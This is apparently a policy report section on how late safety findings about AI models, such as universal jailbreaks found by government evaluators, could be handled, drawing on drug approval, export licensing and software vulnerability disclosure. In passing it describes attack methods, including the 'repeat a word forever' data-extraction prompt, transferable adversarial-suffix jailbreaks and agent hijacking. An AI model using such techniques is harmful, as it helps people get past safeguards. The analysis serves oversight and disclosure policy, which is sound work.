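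Finally, an approved drug changes little. A company needs the FDA's permission for important changes to how it makes the drug, and the agency aims to decide on 90% of those requests within four months. An AI developer may change its safeguards several times in the week before launch and again the week after, so the results of testing Monday's version may not hold for Friday's. If every change needed a new approval on the FDA's timetable, the one-day repair to ChatGPT Agent would have taken months, leaving users exposed to the flaw.

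Being able to change a model quickly also makes some mistakes easier to correct. A developer can update its safeguards for every user at once, while the FDA took 12 years to get Makena off the market. Such updates work only for models that run on the developer's own servers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

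## Late findings in export licensing

Several parts of the US government may want a say in an AI launch, and they may disagree, whereas the FDA alone decides whether a drug can go on sale. Export licensing has had rules for settling such disagreements since 1995. A company may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell sensitive technology, such as advanced chips, abroad. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application, and disputes between the departments go to increasingly senior officials under a fixed procedure until someone decides.

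The Commerce Department can also act much faster, by sending an "is informed" letter like the one that restricted Fable 5.

### Ninety days to a decision

The timetable comes from President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995). *Part 750* of the current Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations sets the same time limits. The count starts when BIS enters a properly completed application in its licensing system, and includes weekends.

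| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Written positions | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
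| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the overall limit for deciding an application or sending it to the President. The President has no deadline. If the departments agree, BIS can skip the steps after the second row and decide by about day 39.

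A department that wants to refuse a licence has to give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it doesn't respond within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the department's first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones. This probably discourages weak objections, because somebody senior has to defend each one.

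The 90-day review can take much longer than 90 calendar days because the clock stops while the company gathers information that a department has requested, while officials check the foreign buyer, and while they consult other governments. If officials need six weeks to confirm that a buyer's factory is what the company says it is, the deadline for a decision moves from day 90 to day 132.

An applicant can't do much if BIS misses the deadline. The regulations don't grant a licence automatically on day 91, and the 1995 order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. How quickly BIS decides can also depend on what senior officials want. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up approval of sales of one Nvidia chip. An exporter without that support might wait much longer,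 although the story doesn't cover ordinary applications.

A department can learn of a problem after its deadline to object. If the Pentagon learns on day 45 that a buyer supplies a foreign army, it has already lost its formal right to object. But it can still tell BIS, which can refuse the licence or, if it has already issued one, revoke it. The government can set strict deadlines partly because it can still act on late information. CAISI and AISI have no such power if they miss a problem before an AI launch.

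### What the applicant is told

When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the company in writing within five days of deciding. This "intent to deny" notice gives the legal basis for the decision and, as far as national security allows, the specific reasons for it. It also describes any changes that would make BIS reconsider, such as dropping one of the buyers, and names an official who can discuss the case.

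The company has 20 days to reply to the notice. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS tells the company by then that the decision has changed. The company then has 45 days to appeal. If BIS decides on day 39 to refuse, the company should have the notice by day 44 and must reply by day 64. The refusal becomes final on day 89, and the company can appeal until day 134.

The notice would be a good model for a letter to an AI developer about a late finding. The appeal is a much weaker protection. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, it goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau that refused the licence. The under secretary must give written reasons but can refuse a hearing, and only has to decide within a "reasonable time". The refusal normally stays in force during the appeal.

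Companies have limited recourse in court. They usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export control decisions from that act, including its sections on court review. A company could still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their authority, but that is generally harder to prove than that their decision was unreasonable. The government can also show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

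Export licences generally last four years, but BIS can change, suspend or revoke them without notice, and can order a carrier to unload goods already in transit. In May 2025 a trade consultant told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that BIS was suspending some of their clients' licences for business with China. Some of these covered "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States, so a suspension could suddenly cut off an engineer's access to their own project.

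### "Is informed" letters

The 90-day procedure applies only when a company needs a licence. An "is informed" letter can impose a licence requirement immediately, even for a product that no published rule restricts.

BIS also has milder options, such as letters that warn a company about a particular foreign buyer, according to a law firm's summary of the bureau's guidance (Crowell & Moring, 2024). The company is then supposed to investigate the warning signs before shipping anything. An AI evaluator could similarly issue a formal written warning that puts a finding on record without stopping the launch.

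The department sometimes uses "is informed" letters to restrict a technology before it has finished writing a general rule. In 2022, it sent them to chip companies before announcing broad restrictions on China that October. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2023) said the practice was becoming more common, and complained that the newly restricted items weren't on the public control list and that companies weren't getting equal treatment. If only one of two competitors gets a letter, the other may be able to keep selling a similar product.

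These letters don't break the 1995 order, because its rules cover how officials decide an application, not how they decide that a company has to apply. If a company gets a letter on Monday and applies for a licence on Tuesday, the other departments may not get a formal say until then, when the product is already off the market. The company may then have to wait 90 days or more for an answer.

The company can probably appeal the letter. The regulations let anyone directly harmed by a BIS action appeal, and the listed exceptions don't include these letters. But the restriction would normally stay in place during the appeal, and when the commerce secretary has signed the letter, as with Fable 5, the official hearing the appeal works for the secretary.

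### Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip mainly for China, to comply with American limits on more powerful chips. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14, officials told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. It also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that these included AMD's MI308.

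The H20 hadn't changed, but Nvidia had built up stock and promised to buy more supplies on the assumption that it could keep selling the chip. Nvidia (2025) reported the cost in May:

- It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had agreed to buy, after first expecting $5.5 billion.
- It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the new requirement, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion.
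- It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

Nvidia expected to lose about $10.5 billion of sales in under four months. This is revenue, not profit, so it can't simply be added to the charge.

The government partly reversed course that summer. In late July, it signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reported that officials began issuing licences to approved buyers that month, although Nvidia dates its licences to August. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia Earnings* (Venema, 2025) said the government would get 15% of the revenue.

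Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Capital Brief reported. But Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, puts sales under the August licences at about $60 million. Nvidia had been selling about that much each day before the April notice, roughly $63 million of H20s.

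Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million of H20 sales that didn't need a licence, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4%, of the charge.

Nvidia's experience with the H200, a more powerful chip, helps explain why permission to sell wasn't enough. The US government licensed small shipments to particular Chinese customers in February 2026, but Nvidia didn't yet know whether China would let the chips in. Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China had been refusing most H200 deliveries. A Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) thinks Beijing would rather build its own chip industry.

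If the H20 could have ended up in a military supercomputer, the lost sales were the cost of preventing that. But officials didn't publish the evidence for this risk in April, or explain in the summer why it had become acceptable. They may have thought that vetting individual buyers was enough. But their public explanation concerned a trade dispute, which a company can't resolve by redesigning a chip.

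### Borrowing the ladder for an AI launch

The export licensing timetable would have helped during the GPT-5.6 preview, when the agencies had no public deadline for finishing their reviews. If missing a deadline had counted as no objection, one slow agency couldn't have held up the release. This rule is less risky than it sounds, because BIS still has to decide whether to grant the licence when an agency doesn't respond.

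The full procedure is too slow for a finding made days before launch. Even if each step took a third as long, the procedure would fill the entire 30-day window for AI models and leave no time for the tests that produce the finding. A shorter version could work, in which the agencies send their written positions to a named official within a day and the official decides the next day. An agency head who disagreed would then have one more day to take the dispute to the cabinet secretaries.

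More senior officials are well placed to decide how much risk to accept, or whether a model's benefit to defenders outweighs any extra help it gives attackers, but badly placed to judge whether a jailbreak works. If Amazon's report on Fable 5 had gone through all these committees, the cabinet secretaries at the end would still have needed someone to run the same tests on other models.

The licensing procedure mainly serves government departments. A company can present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but it can't appeal to the higher committees. An AI developer would need its own right to see the finding and reply, as exporters have when they receive an intent-to-deny notice.

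None of this would have much effect if officials could still send a letter without a review by other departments, as they did with Fable 5. There is a good argument for letting them keep that power. If Nvidia had kept selling H20s at the same rate for another 90 days while departments debated, customers would have received about $5.7 billion more of them. Chinese buyers would probably have ordered even more once they heard about the debate.

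That argument is weaker before an AI launch, when the public doesn't have the model. For a model already on sale, a letter could take effect immediately but expire after, say, two weeks unless the departments confirmed it through the ordinary procedure. Officials could still act quickly, but they would soon have to persuade their colleagues. The H20 requirement instead became indefinite after five days.

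### Why the rules fit a public service poorly

An export licence covers a particular item, the uses the company has described, and the parties named in the application. For physical goods, it also limits the quantity and value. This works for chips because there are few buyers and each shipment has a destination. Nvidia's H200 licence required an inspection in the United States before the chips went to the customer.

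A public AI model has hundreds of millions of users, and anyone can sign up at any time. The same person may ask for a recipe and later for malware, so officials can't approve its uses in advance.

The developer may not know who its users are. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many companies connect AI models to their own software. A French employee of an American bank might use Fable 5 through the bank's coding tool without having an Anthropic account. Anthropic would see a request from the bank, so checking the nationality of its account holders wouldn't be enough.

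Licensing fits a limited release much better than a general one, because a list of trusted partners is much like a list of approved buyers. If export law is officials' strongest tool, they may therefore respond to a late finding by pushing the developer towards a limited release, even when fixing the safeguards for everyone would be better.

AI models are in one respect easier for the government to control than chips, because it can have a developer switch off a hosted model but can't take back a delivered chip. A mistaken order may also be easier to undo for a model. Fable 5 was back within a day, while Nvidia sold almost no H20s in China even after it had licences.

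Officials are trying to adapt export rules to online services. On November 16, 2026, the government issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres serving Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News reports that the data centres will have to certify that they have no such customers. This would be much harder for a chatbot company, because a data centre has far fewer customers and usually knows which companies they are, while chatbot users may have signed up with only an email address.

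## Late findings in software vulnerability disclosure

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser can't keep the browser off the market but can publish the flaw. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure relies on the threat of publication. The researcher reports the flaw to the company privately and gives it a limited time to release a fix before the details become public. CAISI and AISI can't block a launch either, so they have more in common with this researcher than with the FDA or the Commerce Department. But in June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its results, so CAISI lost the main source of influence that such a researcher has.

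### From private report to public notice

The researcher first sends the software's vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor confirms the flaw and works on a fix while both sides keep the flaw secret, an arrangement known as an embargo. When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it with a public notice that describes the flaw and the update users should install.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest. CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the vendor, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The countdown to publication starts with its first attempt at contact, so a vendor can't delay publication by ignoring its emails.

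In October 2000, CERT/CC introduced a 45-day deadline for publishing software flaws, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC also rejects waiting until the vendor is ready, because frustrated researchers then tend to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

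Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, chose a 90-day disclosure deadline. In 2021 it added up to 30 more days for users to install the fix. Willis (2025) explains why a fix can take so long to reach people. When a chipmaker fixes its software, each phone maker has to build the fix into its own update, and then the phone's owner has to install it.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial to get repairs to phone makers faster. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Phone makers then know that a repair should be coming and can ask for it.

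### How AI shortened the deadlines in 2026

A 90-day embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time. Security researcher Himanshu Anand argued that this assumption was no longer safe, The Decoder reported in *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. For most of 2025, reports of AI-discovered flaws came in single or double digits, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Washington think tank IAPS. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 in open-source software, and Anthropic's first Mythos model found thousands of serious ones.

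On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, with a few exceptions. The deadline will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes that the team dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow before publishing because attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

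The table shows when Project Zero publishes the details under each policy, counting from the day of the report.

| Vendor releases the fix on | 2021 policy | Since November 2026 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| No fix by the deadline | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

For now, vendors have a good reason to fix flaws quickly. A vendor that fixes a flaw in 20 days gets more time before publication than it used to, while one that takes 85 days leaves its users only five days to install the update before the details are published.

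Project Zero didn't go straight to a 30-day deadline because vendors warned that attackers would learn about flaws companies weren't yet equipped to fix in time. Vendors might also rush to fix Project Zero's flaws before more serious ones, or give up on meeting the deadline.

The team's records support some of this caution. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 flaws reported in 2026 that vendors had resolved by November 3. They resolved 54 within 90 days and 36 within 60, but only 19 within 30. Two-thirds would therefore have missed a 30-day deadline, although vendors might have worked faster with less time. The 57 exclude unfinished cases, such as six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so a deadline doesn't guarantee a fix even when the researchers work for the vendor.

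Anthropic, which uses its models to look for flaws in other organisations' software, followed three days later. For flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027, it will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not, down from 90 for all flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same main reason as Project Zero, that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

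Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich considers this wait pointless, and even harmful, because it gives users a false sense of secrecy. She is probably right about attackers with good AI models, but the wait may still slow down less capable attackers, who would otherwise get a full explanation.

### How severity scores affect the deadline

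Software companies commonly grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is and how much damage it could do. A score of 9 or more is "critical".

The basic score can be misleading about the size of a problem because it measures the danger to one vulnerable system, not how many such systems there are. Meltdown, a processor flaw that became public in 2018, affected most of the Intel processors then in use. It scored 5.6, or "medium", in the US government's database, partly because an attacker had to already be running a program on the computer.

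Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic sets deadlines by severity and generally accepts the software maintainer's view when they disagree about it. A maintainer could therefore gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as moderate. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it.

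Silvanovich's argument is useful for deciding when to publish. An AI developer with a late finding also has to decide whether to launch, and to do that it needs to know how much harm the problem could cause. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks could help with that decision, even if it would be a poor way to set a disclosure deadline.

### When the vendor objects or misses the deadline

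Some vendors deny that a flaw is real or worth fixing. CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement even when it contradicts CERT/CC's own assessment, so readers can compare the two. Publishing both positions would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute.

VulnCheck, a security company, is stricter. It normally gives vendors 120 days, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* warns that this timeline may no longer apply if a vendor says it won't fix the flaw, so VulnCheck could publish early. This is reasonable because waiting can't produce a fix the vendor has refused to make, and users may be able to protect themselves in other ways.

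The decision is harder when a vendor is trying to fix a flaw but has run out of time. Anthropic may give a vendor that is making progress another 14 days, while VulnCheck gives no extensions. In November, Anthropic admitted that it still hadn't published some serious flaws that were past its 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and publishing an unfixed flaw exposes their users. But a vendor that has seen one deadline pass without consequences has less reason to expect the next one to be enforced.

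### Meltdown and Spectre: a secret shared by many companies

Disclosure is much harder when many companies need to fix the same problem. On June 1, 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre, a way to trick a processor into revealing data that a program shouldn't be able to read. Meltdown was a related flaw, mainly in Intel's chips.

Project Zero's normal deadline would have been August 30, 2017, but it made a rare exception because the repairs involved processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services. The companies agreed to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, 222 days after the first report.

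Linux developers work in public, and outsiders began to guess why they were making such large changes to the way the system handles memory. On January 2, the technology site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel chips. Google and the other researchers published their findings the next day, six days earlier than planned.

The secrecy had let the largest companies prepare, but some smaller cloud providers and operating system projects had no warning. Intel hadn't told the US government's cyber defenders about the flaws, and CERT/CC learned of them when the public did. CERT/CC first advised people to replace their processors, but soon told them to install updates instead. Later that month, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it was making some computers restart unexpectedly.

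Researchers at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology also found Meltdown independently before the announcement. Seven months was a long time to expect nobody else to find the flaw, even before AI could help people search for it.

If a jailbreak worked on several developers' models, the evaluator would have to decide whom to tell. If it told only the largest developers, a smaller one could launch a vulnerable model in the meantime. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, faces the same problem. It generally shares a flaw early with anyone it trusts who can help fix it, often including vendors whose products aren't affected.

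### When a government keeps a flaw for itself

Intelligence agencies also look for flaws, but they have a reason not to report them. An agency can use an unknown flaw in a phone to read a terrorist's messages. But while the agency doesn't report it, a criminal who finds the same flaw can use it against anyone with that phone.

The US government weighs these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either telling the vendor or keeping it secret. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to respond. If they can't agree, a board of departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. When the government chooses disclosure, it normally tells the vendor within seven business days. Every year, it reconsiders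 the flaws it has kept secret.

The charter allows exceptions, including for flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private companies. In its first public figures, the government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, 10 of which it had kept secret in earlier years. It didn't publish how many it was still withholding.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue, an NSA tool for attacking Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, and the group published the tool a month later. On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain. Many victims still had not installed the fix, 59 days after its release.

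AI will probably make these decisions more frequent. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) introduces an article by the cyber policy expert Melissa Hathaway, who describes a growing tension between governments' interests in attack and defence.

An AI evaluator inside such a government could have the same conflict of interest. Suppose it finds a way to hijack an AI agent used by both foreign ministries and American companies. Telling the developer would protect the American companies, but staying quiet might let the evaluator's colleagues in the intelligence services read the ministries' files. In 2025, CAISI found a flaw of roughly this type in ChatGPT Agent and told OpenAI.

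Officials have less reason to keep an ordinary jailbreak of an American model secret, because if they want the model without its safeguards, they can ask the developer for that version. But they might want to keep the jailbreak secret if it also worked on Chinese models. When an evaluator tests how well a model hacks, the model may also find an unknown flaw in a real product, which an intelligence agency could use.

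There is no public evidence that CAISI or AISI has held back a finding for its intelligence value. Both are outside the intelligence agencies, which reduces the risk. But under the White House order of June 2, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and the NSA both collects foreign intelligence and helps defend American systems. The testing agreements could guard against this risk by requiring the evaluator to give the developer every finding within, say, two days, with no exception for intelligence value.

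### Reports to governments

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are already using. A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning about the attacks to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another way to reduce the risk. The reports go to a national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

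While the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned that governments would collect information about unfixed flaws. They said intelligence agencies might misuse it or hackers might steal it. The final law lets the national team delay passing on a report in some cases, which reduces the risk of theft but doesn't address misuse by intelligence agencies.

The duty wouldn't cover most late findings about AI models. Criminals aren't exploiting a jailbreak that an evaluator finds in an unreleased model, and a chatbot available only through a website may fall outside the law. The law is still a useful example of how quickly companies can be expected to report. If a manufacturer can send a short warning within 24 hours, an AI developer could probably do the same when it learns of a serious jailbreak.

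The United States has chosen a voluntary system. The June order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA (the federal cyber defence agency). The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, which was 12 days after the deadline.

Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. At launch, the administration hadn't specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon were managing it together, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that it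 works within VINCE, a platform CISA already used to coordinate vulnerability reports.

Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. In *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), the Internet Governance Project opposes a state-run clearinghouse, warning of groupthink and regulatory capture. It prefers to leave disclosure to companies and researchers, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a successful example.

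That argument seems too optimistic about companies, since Meltdown's smaller victims lost out under an arrangement that companies ran. But a government clearinghouse, especially one the NSA helped set up, needs a clear rule about what its members can do with the flaws they receive, and the June order doesn't contain one.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Some AI researchers already use the disclosure deadlines of software security. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later.

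*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form, so that a developer can quickly see which system has the problem and how to reproduce it. It also calls for developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. Finally, it recommends a shared centre that would pass reports to every developer or other organisation that might need to act.

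CAISI and AISI already have developers' permission to attack their models, so they don't need the legal protection. The shared centre would help them more. An evaluator could report a jailbreak once, and the centre could ask other developers, under embargo, to check their own models.

Developers would still have to settle some basic rules. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, asked in May whether disclosure programmes would accept universal jailbreaks, who would assess them, and what deadline would make sense when a jailbreak affects every customer using the model.

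Some developers pay for jailbreaks, and they can do so before a launch. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it hadn't yet released. After the Fable 5 dispute, it opened a programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of that model and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

Bounties bring in more attackers than any government evaluator could employ, but the developer often sets the terms. When OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards in 2025, participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so they could not publish their findings if OpenAI did nothing. VulnCheck refuses to join programmes that prohibit publication.

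In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose keeping that ability by having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, where they would mostly examine how the companies use AI internally. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A company could remove sensitive information from the reports but not criticism, and the evaluators would tell readers if the missing parts affected the conclusions. If the company didn't deal with a serious concern, the evaluators could take it to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body.

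A quarterly report would come too late for a finding made three days before launch, but the rule about removals would work just as well for a one-page notice. For CAISI, the rule would have to bind officials as well as developers.

### Where a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

Engineers can usually remove an ordinary software flaw completely once they find its cause, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The Spectre vulnerability is more like a jailbreak than most software flaws are, because it came from how modern processors gain speed. Engineers made the original attacks harder, but researchers kept finding new variants for years.

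A reworded jailbreak may survive the fix, so it is hard to tell when a developer has met a deadline. Project Zero had a similar problem with vendors that temporarily switched off part of a product instead of repairing it, and no longer lets the publication date depend on whether a flaw counts as fixed. An evaluator could also use a fixed date for a short public notice about a jailbreak. Publishing the full technique on a fixed date would be riskier, because the developer may never have a complete fix.

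A jailbreak found in one developer's model can also work on rival models. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of apparent nonsense, developed using openly available models, could get past the safeguards of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment is a good reason to check other models before publishing a technique, because one developer's fix wouldn't protect the others.

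Unlike patches for most software, new safeguards for a hosted AI model reach every user at once, so there is no need to allow 30 days for installation.

The timing also differs. Suppose AISI reports a jailbreak on September 28 and the developer launches on October 1. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, the public would hear about the jailbreak on November 12, after using the model for 42 days. Software researchers accept such delays because people usually depend on the product already, and taking it away could do more harm than the flaw. Nobody outside the testing and preview programmes depends on an unreleased model, so the developer can protect the public by launching later.

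## Should an evaluator's finding be able to stop a launch?

After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with a fix that AISI hadn't been able to check, Transformer argued that no AI developer "should be the one who gets to decide" whether a model is safe to release. Under a voluntary regime the developer does decide, unless officials improvise a way to stop it, as they did with Fable 5. The alternative is to give serious findings legal force, so that they delay the launch even if the developer disagrees. The evaluator wouldn't need this power itself, because an agency or a court could use it, with the finding as evidence.

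### The argument for a power to stop

The argument has four premises:

1. Some releases could cause grave harm.
2. An evaluator can detect the danger before the launch.
3. The developer has a stake in going ahead, so it may launch when it should wait.
4. A delay prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in model after model, and developers have launched the models anyway, with no publicly reported catastrophe caused by one of these jailbreaks. This is a good reason to doubt that a typical jailbreak is an emergency, but the record is too short to rule out rare disasters. If one launch in 50 led to a catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten launches without one would still be 82%. The models are also getting more dangerous, as GPT-6 Astra's browser attack showed.

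The premise about detection is weaker. Testers can jailbreak nearly every model, so a rule that stopped a launch for any jailbreak would stop almost every launch. A sensible rule would depend on the jailbreak's severity, which evaluators can at least roughly measure. Testers are also short of time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times from outside evaluators. Evaluators will still make mistakes, but acting on an uncertain finding can be worthwhile if a delay does little harm.

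Developers have reasons to be careful. A disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and OpenAI delayed two models in the late summer of 2026 though no one had publicly asked it to. But if criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, while the developer would have borne much of the cost of waiting. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges this pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real" (Amodei, 2026). Evaluators aren't perfectly neutral either. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who often come from the same small circle. These ties would tend to make evaluators too lenient, so they are a weak argument for leaving the decision to the company.

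The hardest premise to defend is that a delay prevents much harm. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 again after every round of repairs, so a ten-day delay might only replace one jailbreak with another. Meanwhile, defenders have to wait for a useful tool. A delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time well, for example by strengthening and testing the safeguards or warning organisations that attackers are likely to target.

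Even if all four premises are true, they show only that some launches should wait, not that officials would stop the right ones. An administration could use the power to stop launches against a company it dislikes. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". This is a serious objection, but officials can already abuse export controls in the same way. A written law could at least make them give reasons, show evidence and end the delay by a set date.

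Some people who dislike AI regulation also prefer a written law to the Fable 5 approach. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* warned that the order might lead the country toward "something far worse" than a licensing agency. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said the order strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework that would "reduce the frequency with which AI policy is breaking news".

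### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule helps show what the parties are disagreeing about. Delay the launch if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

- *p* is the chance that the finding is real, meaning that the model or jailbreak is as dangerous as the evaluator thinks.
- *L* is the loss to everyone if the finding is real and the launch goes ahead on time.
- *r* is the share of that loss that the delay would avert.
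- *C* is the cost of the delay to everyone, including defenders who have to wait for the model.

Here are two hypothetical findings, each with a proposed ten-day delay. One is a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, and the other is a set of test runs suggesting that the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

| | Cyber, evaluator's view | Cyber, developer's view | Biology, evaluator's view | Biology, developer's view |
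|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 80% | 80% | 2% | 0.1% |
| *L* | $500 million | $500 million | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| *r* | 50% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| *p* × *L* × *r* | $200 million | $40 million | $400 million | $20 million |
| *C* | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Decision | Delay | Launch | Delay | Launch |

The evaluator and the developer agree that the cyber jailbreak is probably real. They disagree about what share of the loss the delay would avert (*r*), because the developer expects attackers to find another jailbreak soon after the fix. The delay is worthwhile if that share is more than 25%. They could narrow the disagreement by checking how long the developer's earlier fixes withstood new attacks.

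The biology dispute is about *p*, the chance that the finding is real. The developer thinks the worrying results are almost certainly a measurement error, while the evaluator isn't so sure. A ten-day delay is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.5%. If two days of further testing would settle the question for $20 million, testing would roughly break even at the developer's own estimate of 0.1%. A brief pause to find out whether a problem is real therefore needs much weaker evidence than a long delay.

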